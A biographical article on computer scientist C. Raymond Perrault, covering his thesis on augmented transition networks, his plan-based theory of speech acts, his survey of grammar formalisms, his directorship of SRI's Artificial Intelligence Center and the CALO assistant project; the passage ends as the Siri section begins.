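# C. Raymond Perrault: computational linguist, SRI research director and AI Index co-chair

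## Mathematical training and the formal study of grammar

C. Raymond Perrault is a computer scientist who helped found the computational study of utterances as planned actions. He directed the Artificial Intelligence Center of SRI International, a nonprofit contract research organisation in Menlo Park, California, for about thirty years, and he co-chaired the committee behind the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report of data on AI. His career spanned the early mathematical theory of grammar, the running of a large AI laboratory and, later, public efforts to measure what AI systems can do.

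Perrault took an honours degree in mathematics at McGill University in Montreal, according to his SRI staff biography, *C. Raymond Perrault*. In a 2024 SRI interview, *The Future of AI*, he recalled enrolling in McGill's first programming class in the late 1960s. He then moved to the University of Michigan for a doctorate in computer and communication sciences. *(Charles) Raymond Perrault*, his entry in the Mathematics Genealogy Project's database of doctoral theses, gives the date as 1975 and the title as *Augmented Transition Networks and Their Relation to Tree Manipulation Systems*.

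The entry names two advisors, whose interests match the two halves of that title. Joyce Friedman had worked on putting grammars into computers. While at Stanford, she wrote *Programmers Manual for a Computer System for Transformational Grammar* (1968) as first author with Bredt and other colleagues, and by the time it appeared she had moved to Michigan. William Rounds worked on the mathematics of trees, and in 1970 he published a paper on mappings and grammars that operate on them.

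### Augmented transition networks

A formal grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings of words are sentences of a language and what structure each has. In a context-free grammar, every rule expands a single symbol regardless of the symbols around it. Five such rules are enough for "John likes Mary": a sentence (S) consists of a noun phrase (NP) and a verb phrase (VP), a verb phrase consists of a verb (V) and a noun phrase, "likes" is a verb, and "John" and "Mary" are noun phrases. A parse tree shows these expansions as branches, with S at the root and the words at the leaves. The tree can be written on one line as (S (NP John) (VP (V likes) (NP Mary))).

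A set of networks, each made of states joined by arcs, can represent the same grammar. Each arc is labelled with a word class, such as "verb", or the name of another network, such as "NP". When the parser reaches a network's name, it saves its place, works through that network and returns. Woods (1970), in *Transition Network Grammars for Natural Language Analysis*, called this a recursive transition network and noted that it has the same power as a context-free grammar. It also has the same weakness, because it does not relate a question to the matching statement.

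Noam Chomsky's transformational grammar starts from a "deep structure" tree and applies transformations, rules that move, copy or delete parts of the tree, until it reaches the sentence as spoken. A parser has to work back from the sentence to the deep structure, and Woods pointed out that almost every transformation becomes optional in reverse. The number of paths to explore can then grow exponentially with the number of transformations.

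Woods's remedy was the augmented transition network (ATN), in which each arc has a condition to test and a list of actions to perform. The actions put words or pieces of tree into named registers, and the parser builds the final tree from the registers' contents. His example was the sentence "Does John like Mary?", which his network parses as follows.

| Input | Move between states | Register contents set |
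|---|---|---|
| Does | S to Q2 | AUX = does; TYPE = Q (question) |
| John | Q2 to Q3 | SUBJ = (NP John) |
| like | Q3 to Q4 | V = like |
| Mary | Q4 to Q5 | VP = (VP (V like) (NP Mary)) |
| end of sentence | exit from Q5 | none |

On exit the parser copies TYPE, SUBJ, AUX and VP, in that order, into a template and returns (S Q (NP John) does (VP (V like) (NP Mary))). The auxiliary "does" comes first in the question but after the subject in the tree. For the statement "John does like Mary", the parser takes a different route through the same network. The noun phrase comes first, so the parser sets TYPE to DCL, for declarative. The resulting tree is the same except that DCL replaces Q. A network without registers could accept both sentences, but its trees would follow the word order of each.

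An ATN with arbitrary conditions and actions on its arcs can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. This generality made ATNs convenient for people building practical systems. *Augmenting ATNs* (1977), a conference paper on a language-understanding system called PLANES, described ATNs as a popular and effective tool but focused mainly on fixing their shortcomings.

### Tree transducers and the thesis

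The same generality makes ATNs hard to reason about. One way to understand such a formalism is to compare it with another whose mathematics is better known. Linguists and computer scientists call two formalisms weakly equivalent if they can describe the same sets of strings, and strongly equivalent if they also assign those strings the same trees. Recursive transition networks and context-free grammars are weakly but not strongly equivalent. A network can loop through "S and S and S" any number of times and attach all the clauses to one node. A context-free grammar has a finite list of rules, each of fixed length, so it has to build a long list of clauses by nesting.

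The tree manipulation systems of Perrault's title belong to the same family as the tree transducer, a machine that takes a tree as input and produces another tree. A top-down transducer starts at the root in some state. At each node, its state and the node's label determine which fragment of the new tree it writes and which states it passes to the branches below. *Tree-Transducers and Syntax-Connected Transductions*, by Schreiber, notes that such machines can permute, copy or erase parts of their input as well as relabel it. Transformations do much the same to deep structures, and an ATN achieves similar effects by holding phrases in registers and placing them later. It is therefore natural to ask how far the two devices coincide.

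*Augmented transition networks and their relation to tree transducers* (1976), a journal article with nearly the same title as the thesis, appeared in *Information Sciences*. It cites Woods's paper, Rounds's work on trees and a study of the generative power of transformational grammars. Perrault also worked on the limits of the transducers themselves. Perrault's *Intercalation Theorems for Tree Transducer Languages* (1975) deals with what theorists more often call pumping lemmas. Such a lemma shows that, for every language in a class, any long enough string contains places where one can insert more material in a regular pattern and still have a string of the language. A language without this property is outside the class.

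Perrault's theorem concerned the string languages obtained by running a top-down transducer over a recognisable set of trees (one that a finite-state machine can check) and reading off the leaves. He used it to prove that two transducers in succession can produce languages that no single one can. The result is purely theoretical, and research on the theory continues. Maneth and Seidl (2025), in *When is a Bottom-Up Deterministic Tree Translation Top-Down Deterministic?*, proved for two classes of transducer that one can decide whether a given machine's translation could be carried out without look-ahead (advance information about the parts of the tree below).

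### Toronto

Perrault joined the University of Toronto in 1974, a year before the date on his doctorate, and rose from assistant to full professor before leaving for SRI in 1983. At Toronto he moved from studying the form of sentences to studying how people use them, and with his students he developed a theory of speech acts, the actions people perform by speaking.

Accounts of his career usually associate three people with that period. James Allen completed his doctorate under Perrault in 1979. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists two more Toronto doctorates under him, Alexander Borgida's in 1977 and Robin Cohen's in 1983. It does not list Philip Cohen, who completed his thesis, *On Knowing What to Say* (Cohen, 1978), at Toronto. The catalogue record for that thesis lists no supervisor.

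Perrault, Allen and Cohen wrote *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* together in 1978, when Cohen had already moved to the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. In *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, Cohen and Perrault (1979) acknowledged support from Toronto's computer science department and pointed to Cohen's thesis program as the working version of their theory. Henry Kautz received a master's degree under Perrault in 1982 and a doctorate under Allen at the University of Rochester in 1987.

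### The 1984 survey

Perrault returned to formal grammar at the end of his Toronto years. He presented a first survey of the field at the 1983 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. An expanded version, *On the Mathematical Properties of Linguistic Theories*, opened Computational Linguistics' 1984 *Special Issue on Mathematical Properties of Grammatical Formalisms*. He was guest editor of the issue, and Allen was by then editor of the journal. For each theory, Perrault examined which languages its grammars can describe and how long it takes to decide whether a string of words belongs to one of them. He did not address which theory describes languages best.

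The measure for the first question is a hierarchy of language classes. Context-free languages are near the bottom, followed by context-sensitive, recursive and, at the top, recursively enumerable languages. For a recursive language, some procedure can always decide whether a string belongs to the language. For a recursively enumerable language, a program can list all the sentences but may never be able to rule a string out. The usual measure for the second question is an upper bound on worst-case running time. A method runs in time O(g(n)) if there are constants K and n₀ such that it takes fewer than K·g(n) steps on every input of length n greater than n₀. With a bound of O(n³), doubling the length of a sentence multiplies the bound by eight.

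| Theory | Languages it can describe | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Context-free grammar | Context-free | O(n³), or O(n²) if the grammar is unambiguous |
| Transformational grammar (Chomsky's 1960s model) | All recursively enumerable | No general procedure |
| Lexical-functional grammar | Context-sensitive, including all context-free | NP-complete for some languages |
| Generalized phrase structure grammar | Context-free if its metarules use only finite abbreviations | As for context-free grammar |
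| Tree adjunct grammar | More than context-free, less than context-sensitive | O(n⁴), by personal communication |
| Stratificational grammar | All recursively enumerable | No general procedure |

The finding on transformational grammar is due to Stanley Peters and Robert Ritchie. Their short proof starts with any rules that generate a recursively enumerable set, pads the right-hand sides with a blank symbol so that no rule shortens a string, and adds a single transformation that deletes the blanks. Deletion makes the grammars this powerful because it allows a short sentence to come from an enormous deep structure. Rounds, Perrault's former advisor, showed that if deletion is limited so that no cycle of transformations shortens the string and deleted material stays recoverable, the grammars describe exactly the languages that a machine can recognise in exponential time.

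In a companion article in the issue, *Strong Generative Capacity, Weak Generative Capacity and Modern Linguistic Theories*, Berwick (1984) recalled that some linguists saw the Peters and Ritchie result as a turning point and adopted theories designed to avoid such power. He thought the merits of that move were far from obvious. Berwick also formalised government and binding, Chomsky's newer theory, and proved that its languages are recursive. Perrault welcomed the attempt but observed that the formalisation left out the mechanisms needed for passives.

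Lexical-functional grammar, one of the newer theories, also had computational problems. It replaces transformations with information in the lexicon and links between two levels of structure. Berwick had shown that it can encode a standard NP-complete problem, deciding whether some assignment of truth values makes a logical formula true. Unless P equals NP, some of its languages therefore have no polynomial-time recogniser. The encoding uses only basic parts of the theory, such as feature agreement and ambiguous words, so Perrault doubted that any simple change would help.

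Generalized phrase structure grammar has metarules, which make new rules out of old ones. If a variable in a metarule may stand for a string of any length, and the metarules may use categories that the grammar never introduces, one such variable is enough to generate every recursively enumerable set. Stratificational grammar couples separate grammars for different levels of language. Borgida, Perrault's first doctoral student, showed that two context-free levels together can generate any recursively enumerable language. If the upper level is restricted to right-recursive rules, however, the grammar can generate only context-free languages, no matter how powerful the lower level is.

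Linguists can use such facts to reject a theory as too weak. Perrault found most published arguments that natural languages exceed context-free grammar unconvincing, and thought the best evidence was Stuart Shieber's on Swiss German. A Swiss German subordinate clause can run "we the children Hans the house let help paint". The nouns come first and the verbs follow in the same order, so the pairings cross. "Let" also requires its noun in the accusative and "help" in the dative. A context-free grammar can match pairs that nest, like brackets, but it cannot keep count of two kinds that cross.

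Perrault was more sceptical of the opposite use, which is to reject a theory as too strong. That argument assumes that every possible human language is decidable. Chomsky denied this, holding that the possible languages are the learnable ones. Perrault supported the denial with a small example, in which one sample string is chosen from an undecidable language and one from its complement. A learner who settles on the language whose sample is heard first will have learned an undecidable language.

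People understand sentences quickly, which seems at odds with bounds of n² or worse. Perrault answered that the bounds describe worst cases on long inputs, whereas people's speed is observed on everyday sentences, in which meaning helps. He also wanted measurements on short, hard strings, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". A parser might also use a fast, restricted method on most sentences and fall back on a general one when that fails. If human parsing works this way, he argued, processing times should jump for sentences the fast method cannot handle.

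## Utterances as planned actions

The theory of speech acts began with the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that some sentences are neither true nor false. A person who says "I hereby suggest you leave" is making a suggestion, not reporting one. Austin came to treat every utterance as an action. He separated what a speaker does in speaking, such as requesting or warning, from the effects on the listener, such as persuading or frightening, which the speaker cannot guarantee. John Searle then listed conditions for performing each act properly. For a request, for example, the listener must be able to do what is asked, the speaker must want it done, and it must not be obvious that the listener would do it anyway. Paul Grice added that communication depends on recognising intentions. Slamming a door in someone's face communicates anger only if the other person realises that the slammer did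 it on purpose and wanted them to know it.

Cohen and Perrault tried to specify the intentions behind a request or a statement. AI planning programs already represented physical actions by their preconditions and effects, and searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal. Cohen and Perrault represented speech acts in the same way, except that the effects are changes in what people believe and want. They credited the idea to earlier work by Bruce and Schmidt and saw their own contribution as giving it a sound methodological basis. They considered only requests, statements and questions, in conversations with a fixed practical purpose such as buying something. They left out promises and warnings, which would also have required an account of obligation and benefit.

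### Beliefs, wants and operators

The theory has to represent beliefs about other people's beliefs. If Ann disagrees with Bob, she has her own belief and a belief about his, which makes two levels. If she has lied to him successfully, there are three, because she believes that he believes that she believes something she does not. If Bob suspects the lie, he needs four. Cohen and Perrault saw no upper limit, and mutual belief (both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on) requires infinitely many levels. Cohen's thesis program represented mutual belief in a finite form.

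Each action is a planning operator with preconditions and effects. As in STRIPS, an earlier planning system, an action changes nothing except its listed effects and whatever follows from them, so nobody has to specify that a telephone call leaves the height of the Eiffel Tower unchanged. In their first versions, the MOVE, REQUEST and INFORM operators also have a "want" precondition, which requires the agent to want to perform the action.

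| Operator | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MOVE | The agent is at the starting place | The agent is at the destination |
| REQUEST | The speaker believes that the hearer can do the act, and that the hearer believes this too | The hearer believes that the speaker wants the act done |
| CAUSE-TO-WANT | The other person believes that the agent wants the act done | The other person wants to do the act |
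| INFORM | The speaker believes the proposition | The hearer believes that the speaker believes it |
| CONVINCE | The other person believes that the agent believes the proposition | The other person believes it |

In Cohen and Perrault's main example, a planning system and a man called John are in a room, and the system's goal is for John to be outside. The system works backwards from the goal:

1. MOVE would put John outside, so the system adds John's moving out to the plan.
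2. MOVE requires John to be in the room, which he is. It also requires him to want to move, and the system does not believe that he does. His wanting to move becomes a new goal.
3. CAUSE-TO-WANT would achieve that goal, provided that John believes the system wants him to move.
4. REQUEST would give John that belief. Its preconditions are that the system believes John can move and believes that John thinks so too. To be able to move out, John only has to be in the room, and the system believes that both of them know he is there. The plan is complete.

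When the system carries out the plan, the order is reversed. It makes the request, John comes to want to leave, and he leaves.

Some of Searle's conditions are unnecessary as rules about requests. If the system believed that John already wanted to leave, planning would stop at step 2 and it would make no request, so the condition that the act must not be obvious follows from sensible planning in general. Similarly, the system plans the request because it wants John to move, so the condition that the speaker must want the act needs no separate rule.

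CAUSE-TO-WANT is the weakest part of the plan. John comes to want to leave merely because he knows that the system wants him to, and Cohen and Perrault acknowledged that this trivialises the process. They had a good reason for making it a separate step, however, because a request that John understands but refuses is still a request.

The system could also say "I want you to leave", which is an INFORM about what it wants. This gives John the same belief as a REQUEST, but in the first definitions only REQUEST checked whether John thought he was able to move. Cohen and Perrault moved that check to CAUSE-TO-WANT, so it applies to both. The two still differ in that someone who has said "I want you to leave" can later protest that they were only stating a wish, which is much harder after an outright request.

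### Requests to speak

Cohen and Perrault proposed a test for such definitions. Given a set of beliefs and goals, the definitions should produce plans for all the speech acts that a person could appropriately perform in that situation, and for no others. They applied the test by intuition and did not collect data. One especially demanding part of the test is that REQUEST has to work when the act requested is another speech act, since people can ask each other to perform almost any action, including speaking.

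A question is a request to inform, but the system could not plan one with the first definitions. To plan "Where is Mary?", it would have to request that Joe INFORM it of a particular proposition, such as that Mary is in the kitchen. But if it knew which proposition to ask for, it would not need to ask. Instead, it needs to believe that Joe knows where Mary is. In logical notation, this is "∃x JOE BELIEVE (Mary's location = x)", which means there is some place that Joe believes to be Mary's location. "JOE BELIEVE ∃x (Mary's location = x)" means only that Joe believes Mary is somewhere.

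The solution was to add two kinds of informing. In INFORMREF, the speaker tells the hearer the value of a description, such as Mary's location. In INFORMIF, the speaker tells the hearer whether something is true, which covers yes/no questions. The system can plan to request either without knowing the answer. Cohen's thesis had achieved the same result in another way. The published article credits this clearer formulation to Allen and the operators' names to Woods, who invented the ATN.

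"Ask Tom to open the door" revealed a different fault. Suppose the system can speak only to John and wants him to ask Tom. John's request to Tom has the precondition that John believes Tom can open the door, so the system could not form the plan unless it already believed that John believed this. People ordinarily make requests through a go-between without knowing what the go-between thinks.

Cohen and Perrault changed the precondition of REQUEST from "the speaker believes that the hearer can do the act" to "the hearer can do the act". When the system asks John to ask Tom to open the door, it then only has to believe for itself that Tom can open it. John must still come to believe this before he will pass the request on, but he infers from the request that the system thinks the preconditions hold, and he adopts that belief through CONVINCE. Cohen and Perrault called this a side effect of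 the request, and it works through any number of go-betweens.

They revised INFORM in the same way, so that a person can plan to have a child tell someone that the key is in the closet without assuming that the child believes it. INFORMREF and INFORMIF kept the condition on the speaker's knowledge, because a messenger cannot give an answer he does not have. If John asks Tom to say where the key is, Tom may gather as a side effect that John thinks Tom knows, but he does not learn where it is. If Tom does not know, the system has to plan another request, for John to tell him.

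### Surface acts and intended acts

The 1979 article covered how a speaker chooses a speech act, but not how the speaker words it. The same words can be used for different acts. A parent leaving a child at a station may ask "Do you know when the train leaves?" and want only a yes, while a stranger asking the same thing probably wants the time. Perrault and Allen approached the problem from the listener's side, through plan recognition, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980).

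They started from ordinary helpfulness. A customer asks a store clerk "Where are the steaks?" and the clerk replies "How many do you want?" The clerk has decided to fetch the steaks after working out that the customer wants some, and may do so even if the customer meant to get them personally. An indirect request differs because the speaker intends the listener to reason this way, and the listener realises it.

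Perrault and Allen separated surface acts from intended ones. A surface act depends on the form of the sentence. An imperative is a surface request, a declarative sentence is a surface inform, and a question is a surface request to inform. The intended acts, REQUEST and INFORM, each have a "body", the intermediate state through which the speaker achieves the act's effect. For REQUEST, the body is that the hearer believes the speaker wants the action done, and the effect is that the hearer wants to do it. "Pass the salt" is the standard way to produce that belief, but other sentences can too.

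The listener moves from the surface act to the intended one by plan inference rules, most of which reverse a rule for making plans:

- **Action–effect:** someone who wants an action done plausibly wants its effect.
- **Precondition–action:** someone who wants a precondition to hold plausibly wants the action that it allows.
- **Body–action:** someone who wants the body of an action to come about plausibly wants the action.
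- **Know-positive:** someone who wants to know whether something is true plausibly wants it to be true. The know-negative rule is the same, except that the person wants it to be false.

These rules yield plausible guesses rather than valid conclusions. A listener can apply them to what the speaker wants or to what the speaker wants the listener to recognise, but only the second application leads to an indirect speech act. The table's middle rows describe wants that the speaker intends the listener to recognise.

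| Rule applied | "Pass the salt" | "Can you pass the salt?" |
|---|---|---|
| None (surface act) | Surface request to pass the salt | Surface request to say whether the hearer can pass the salt |
| Action–effect | The speaker wants the hearer to pass the salt | The speaker wants the hearer to say whether they can pass it |
| Action–effect | Not needed | The speaker wants to know whether the hearer can pass it |
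| Know-positive | Not needed | The speaker wants the hearer to be able to pass it |
| Precondition–action | Not needed | The speaker wants the hearer to pass it |
| Body–action | REQUEST to pass the salt | REQUEST to pass the salt |

A listener could stop early on the right-hand side and treat the sentence as a yes/no question. Heuristics decide between the interpretations by rating plans. A plan's rating falls if its preconditions are false, if the person meant to act cannot do so, or if its effects already hold or are unwanted. When several incompatible inferences are possible, the rating is divided among them. The listener prefers inferences that the speaker intended, unless there are too many for the speaker to have counted on any one of them. At a dinner table, everyone can see that the listener is able to pass the salt, so the request is the better interpretation because the speaker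 would learn nothing new from a literal question.

The same rules explain why "Do you know that the train is late?" can be a way of telling someone that it is late, while "Do you believe that the train is late?" is only a question. For the first question, the know-negative rule would mean that the speaker wants the hearer not to know about the delay, but asking the question reveals it. That leaves the know-positive rule, which leads to INFORM. For the second, the speaker might want either answer, so the listener takes the question literally.

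### The case against conversational postulates

The main rival account came from the linguists David Gordon and George Lakoff. They listed conditions for a sincere request: the speaker wants the act done, and the hearer can do it, is willing to do it and would not do it without being asked. They then proposed "conversational postulates", under which a speaker can convey a request by asserting the condition about the speaker, as in "I want you to pass the salt", or by asking about a condition on the hearer, as in "Can you pass the salt?"

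Perrault and Allen objected that the postulates do not cover "Is the salt near you?" or "John asked me to ask you to pass the salt". Adding more postulates would not explain why "Do I want the salt?" fails as a request. On the plan-based account, it fails because people learn nothing by asking others what they themselves want. "Does he want to pass the salt?" is a reasonable question, but the answer brings the speaker no closer to getting the salt from the hearer. The postulates also do not connect requests with statements. "I want you to know that the train is late" can inform the hearer, but "Do I want you to know that the train is late?" cannot, just as "Do I want the salt?" cannot serve as a request. One set of inference rules accounts for both cases because the rules refer to actions and goals instead of English sentence types.

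The argument is persuasive as an explanation of why these sentences can be requests, but less so as a prediction of when people use them that way. "Can you reach the salt?" normally conveys a request and "Are you able to reach the salt?" normally does not, but the rules treat them alike. Perrault and Allen conceded that the ratings might have to depend on syntax. They also could not explain why "please" fits at the end of "Can you close the window?" but not at the end of "It's cold in here", although both can be requests to close the window.

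### The railway clerk program

For his 1979 thesis, Allen implemented the recognition process in a program that simulated an information clerk at a railway station. The setting was realistic but limited, since conversations with a clerk are short and passengers have few goals. The program parsed simple English sentences with an ATN and output the speech acts it recognised and their content, such as a request to be told a train's departure time.

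According to Perrault and Allen, the program could handle all the examples in their article, but they reported no accuracy rate and no trial on sentences from real passengers. The program therefore showed that the theory was precise enough to implement, but not how often it would interpret people correctly. They expected an efficient practical system to take shortcuts through many of the inference chains, and they valued the full account as a way to judge whether such a system was right.

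### Perfect reasoners and self-deceiving liars

Both articles assume that agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs and never hold contradictory beliefs. An agent who knew the rules of chess, for example, would also know whether White can force a win. Cohen and Perrault called these properties unfortunate and wrote that the logic should be weakened. They thought a faithful model would need to account for degrees of belief, reasons for belief and failures to draw conclusions.

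CONVINCE has a stranger consequence, which Cohen and Perrault pointed out in a footnote. Suppose Ann lies to Bob that a shop is shut, and Bob replies that he is convinced. Ann now believes that Bob believes the shop is shut. CONVINCE requires nothing more, so Ann can come to believe her own lie. Cohen and Perrault called this behaviour bizarre and left it for further research.

Perrault returned to the problem at SRI. In *An Application of Default Logic to Speech Act Theory* (1990), a chapter in a book that Cohen edited with Morgan and Pollack, he argued that earlier approaches had paid too little attention to what people believe before an utterance. A statement may be insincere, joking or indirect, so it does not always have the same effect. Raymond Reiter's default logic allows rules with exceptions. Under a simple default p ⇒ q, one may conclude q if p holds and q is consistent with everything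 else.

Appelt and Konolige summarised the theory in *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory for Reasoning about Speech Acts* (1988), two years before the chapter appeared. One default is that a person who utters a declarative sentence believes it. Another, called belief transfer, is that if x believes that y believes P, then x believes P. A fixed axiom makes earlier beliefs persist. If Ann knows that the shop is open but tells Bob that it is closed, her earlier belief blocks the transfer, so she does not come to believe her own lie. Bob has no contrary belief, so he comes to believe her.

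The repair works only if the liar has an opinion on the matter. If Ann has no idea whether the shop is shut and says that it is, she can conclude that Bob believes her, and nothing prevents the belief from transferring back to her. Persistence also means that if Bob already believes the shop is open, nobody can change his mind by talking to him. Appelt and Konolige, who also worked at SRI, added that a program could not apply belief transfer efficiently. The rule keeps applying to its own result when the program works backwards from a goal, and it generates many irrelevant beliefs when the program works forwards.

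They proposed a logic that ranks sources of evidence, so that what a person already knows can override the effect of an utterance. They used it in a program that plans utterances. In *Speech Acts for Dialogue Agents*, Traum judged that their version was easier to implement and solved problems with the defaults, but was less simple than Perrault's.

### Dialogue systems and agent languages

Traum called the Toronto work by Allen, Cohen and Perrault probably the most influential AI research on speech acts up to the time of his review. The general idea of interpreting an utterance by finding the plan behind it was already circulating in the mid-1970s, and Traum credited Bruce with the first attempt to connect speech acts with AI planning. The Toronto group supplied detailed definitions that others could criticise and extend.

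Much of the work extending this approach concerned longer conversations. Allen and Perrault had given a fuller account of the inference process in another 1980 article, and Traum describes how the same approach explains help the speaker didn't ask for, as when a listener notices an obstacle in the speaker's plan and mentions it. Diane Litman and Allen then moved from single utterances to whole dialogues, distinguishing plans for carrying out a task from plans for managing the conversation, such as asking for clarification. Elizabeth Hinkelman addressed the approach's neglect of sentence form by using linguistic cues to suggest possible speech acts and plan inference to rule some out.

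Cohen took a different direction with Hector Levesque. They defined intentions as goals to which an agent stays committed, and derived the effects of speech acts from general principles of rational cooperation. On their account, a hearer does not have to identify which speech act the speaker has performed, as long as the hearer does what the speaker wants. David Sadek used a similar logic in a working spoken dialogue system called AGS.

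Speech acts also became a basis for messages between programs. In KQML, a language developed in the early 1990s, each message carries a label for the act it performs, such as asking or telling, so the receiver does not have to infer it. The labels come from Austin's idea of performatives, and the connection with Toronto is clearest in later work to define them. Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language speech-acts*, warned that without precise meanings, two designers could interpret the same label differently. They redefined a request as an attempt to form a team. The requester makes a commitment to the other agent, and if that agent confirms, both are bound to the goal until they mutually believe that it has been achieved, has become impossible or no longer matters. In the 1979 definition, a request changed only what the hearer believed. Cohen and Perrault's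 article was reprinted in 2003 as the opening chapter of a collection on communication in multiagent systems.

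## Directing SRI's Artificial Intelligence Center and serving the field

In 1983 Perrault moved from a university department to SRI, which depends on research contracts. Stanford University's trustees founded SRI in 1946, and it became independent of the university in 1970, according to HuffPost. Its sponsors include governments, businesses and foundations (SRI, 2011).

Researchers at a contract laboratory such as SRI need a sponsor for most of their work, and the sponsor has a large say in which problems they study. University professors often need grants too, but they are paid partly to teach and largely choose their own problems. SRI's main sponsor was the US government, which was funding more than 80 percent of its research when SRI executives Bill Mark and Norman Winarsky gave interviews for Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010).

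Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities, small businesses and nonprofits can keep the rights to inventions they make with federal money. SRI used those rights to license technology to other firms or start companies. Staff with an idea for a product had to explain what need it met, how it worked, what its benefits were and who the competitors were. A commercialization board then looked for weaknesses and considered whether to license the technology or start a company. Xconomy reported that SRI launched more than 2,000 projects a year and that only three or four companies came out of them.

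### The Center for the Study of Language and Information

Perrault's first project in California was the Center for the Study of Language and Information (CSLI), which researchers from Stanford, SRI and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center founded at Stanford early in 1983. Its announcement in The FINITE STRING, a newsletter for computational linguists, listed 17 senior members, or "principals", including Perrault and four others from SRI. The associate director was Stanley Peters, whose result with Ritchie on transformational grammar Perrault discussed in his 1984 survey.

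CSLI's first research programme dealt with "situated language", meaning language as people or machines with limited resources use it in real circumstances. Perrault managed one of its 16 projects, on communication, which continued his Toronto research on speech acts. The project aimed to explain how utterances change people's mental states and how those states limit what people can do by speaking. It was to draw on the semantics of programming languages, and an important test was whether one theory could cover questions, commands and statements. CSLI expected this work, combined with a project on reasoning and planning under Stanley Rosenschein of SRI, to produce algorithms for planning and recognising complex actions. CSLI closed in 2025.

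### Running the laboratory

According to SRI, Perrault directed its Artificial Intelligence Center (AIC) from 1988 to 2017, although at least one other biography gives 1987 as the start. The laboratory had opened in 1966 and was already well known when he took over. Many of the achievements listed in SRI's *Artificial Intelligence Center* came before he joined SRI, including the mobile robot Shakey, the A* algorithm for finding the shortest path through a network, and STRIPS, the planning system whose treatment of actions Cohen and Perrault had adopted in Toronto.

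During Perrault's directorship, the AIC worked on computer vision, natural language, machine learning, logical and probabilistic reasoning, and planning and scheduling. Its researchers applied these methods to robotics, surveillance, bioinformatics and virtual assistants. FASTUS, a system for extracting information from text, dates from the 1990s. BioCyc, a family of databases on microbial genomes and biochemical pathways, has more than 11,000 licensed users. Besides Siri, companies built on the laboratory's technology include Tempo AI, which Salesforce bought, and Summly, which Yahoo bought.

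SRI credits Perrault with leading the laboratory, not with inventing these systems. His own research there was mainly on natural language, including work on default logic and speech acts published in 1990. Since stepping down as director, he has supported business development and special projects in the SRI division that includes the AIC.

### CALO

Perrault had a more direct role in CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes, as co-principal investigator from 2002 to 2009. Mark was principal investigator and Adam Cheyer was chief architect. Another colleague was responsible for integrating the system, according to SRI's *Girish Acharya*. SRI's biography of Perrault does not describe how he and Mark divided their duties. In 2007 DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded CALO, gave the project's management team an award for excellence.

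CALO was part of DARPA's PAL programme. In *Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL)*, DARPA complained that existing software was brittle and that programmers had to prepare it for every contingency. It wanted systems that could reason, learn from experience, take instructions, explain what they were doing and cope with surprises. The military purpose was to shrink command centres, which needed hundreds of staff to support a few decision-makers. *An introduction to CALO* (van Bergen, 2017) quotes a programme announcement that derives CALO's name from the Latin "calonis" and translates the word as "soldier's assistant".

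Even so, the researchers built an assistant for office workers. Mark told Xconomy that DARPA had asked for this because the team included about 20 universities, and offices were the one setting everyone knew. This choice also let the researchers use the system themselves.

Accounts of the project's size differ. DARPA awarded SRI $22 million in 2003, according to SRI's *75 Years of Innovation*. SRI's *Artificial intelligence* gives a total of $150 million over five years, with more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions, but does not make clear whether the money was for CALO alone or for all of PAL. *Janet Murdock*, SRI's biography of a leader of CALO's evaluation, puts the available funding at $200 million. HuffPost counted 500 people in 27 teams. The partners included the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Massachusetts.

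### How the assistant learned

DARPA required CALO to learn "in the wild", which AFCEA, a military communications association, explained as learning from exposure to its surroundings without help from programmers. The assistant was supposed to learn which people, projects and topics mattered by observing its user's work. If someone pulled out of a meeting, CALO could use what it had learned about that person's role to determine whether to cancel, and then find a new time and room. It could also collect documents for a meeting, transcribe the discussion and list the tasks people had agreed on.

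CALO's calendar assistant, PTIME, shows how one part of the system learned. Neil Yorke-Smith, a member of the team that built it, described the process in *Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018):

1. The user makes a request, such as "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim". PTIME turns it into constraints on the time, place and participants.
2. PTIME looks for schedules that satisfy the constraints and match what it has learned about the user's preferences. The constraints are "soft", so if no schedule satisfies them all, PTIME can relax some of them. It can also propose moving existing meetings.
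3. PTIME typically shows the user ten possible schedules, including some that rank highly and some chosen for variety.
4. The user picks one. PTIME compares it with the rejected schedules, updates its model of the user's preferences and uses the new model for the next request.

PTIME can infer preferences from repeated choices, so the user never has to state a general rule such as "no meetings before ten". The variety in step 3 helps because PTIME would learn very little from a choice among ten nearly identical schedules.

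### Testing CALO

CALO was tested every year on what it had learned, and DARPA used the results of these "go/no-go" tests to decide whether to pay for another year. DARPA funded all five years, so CALO evidently learned enough to satisfy it. However, the accounts by SRI and Yorke-Smith do not give the scores, and passing the tests does not show how much the learning would have helped an ordinary user.

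The test conditions also limit what the passes show. Yorke-Smith, who had first-hand knowledge, wrote that the experiments measured improvement in a controlled environment that simulated a period of real use. HuffPost, by contrast, said CALO had learned from uncontrolled, real-life experience. Yorke-Smith and his colleagues later concluded that the evaluation had paid too little attention to whether the technology was useful and easy to use.

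They tested in the laboratory because it was hard to collect enough data without a fully working system in everyday use, and making the software robust enough for that would have added considerably to development costs (Berry, Donneau-Golencer, Duong and colleagues, 2017, *Evaluating intelligent knowledge systems*). CALO's researchers used it themselves during development, but HuffPost reported that it was still too rough to install on office workers' computers.

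The evidence of a benefit to users is clearer for RADAR, another assistant in the PAL programme, built at Carnegie Mellon. *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System* (2007) compared people using conventional tools, RADAR without learning and RADAR with learning, and found that learning improved overall performance. This supports the idea behind PAL but does not show how well CALO worked, because RADAR was a separate system.

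### From CALO to Siri

Siri, the voice assistant that Apple put on the iPhone in 2011, is CALO's best-known descendant. Biographies of Perrault often mention the connection, and Stanford HAI's *Ray Perrault* lists Siri among the technologies developed on CALO, but people who worked on Siri describe a more complicated history.

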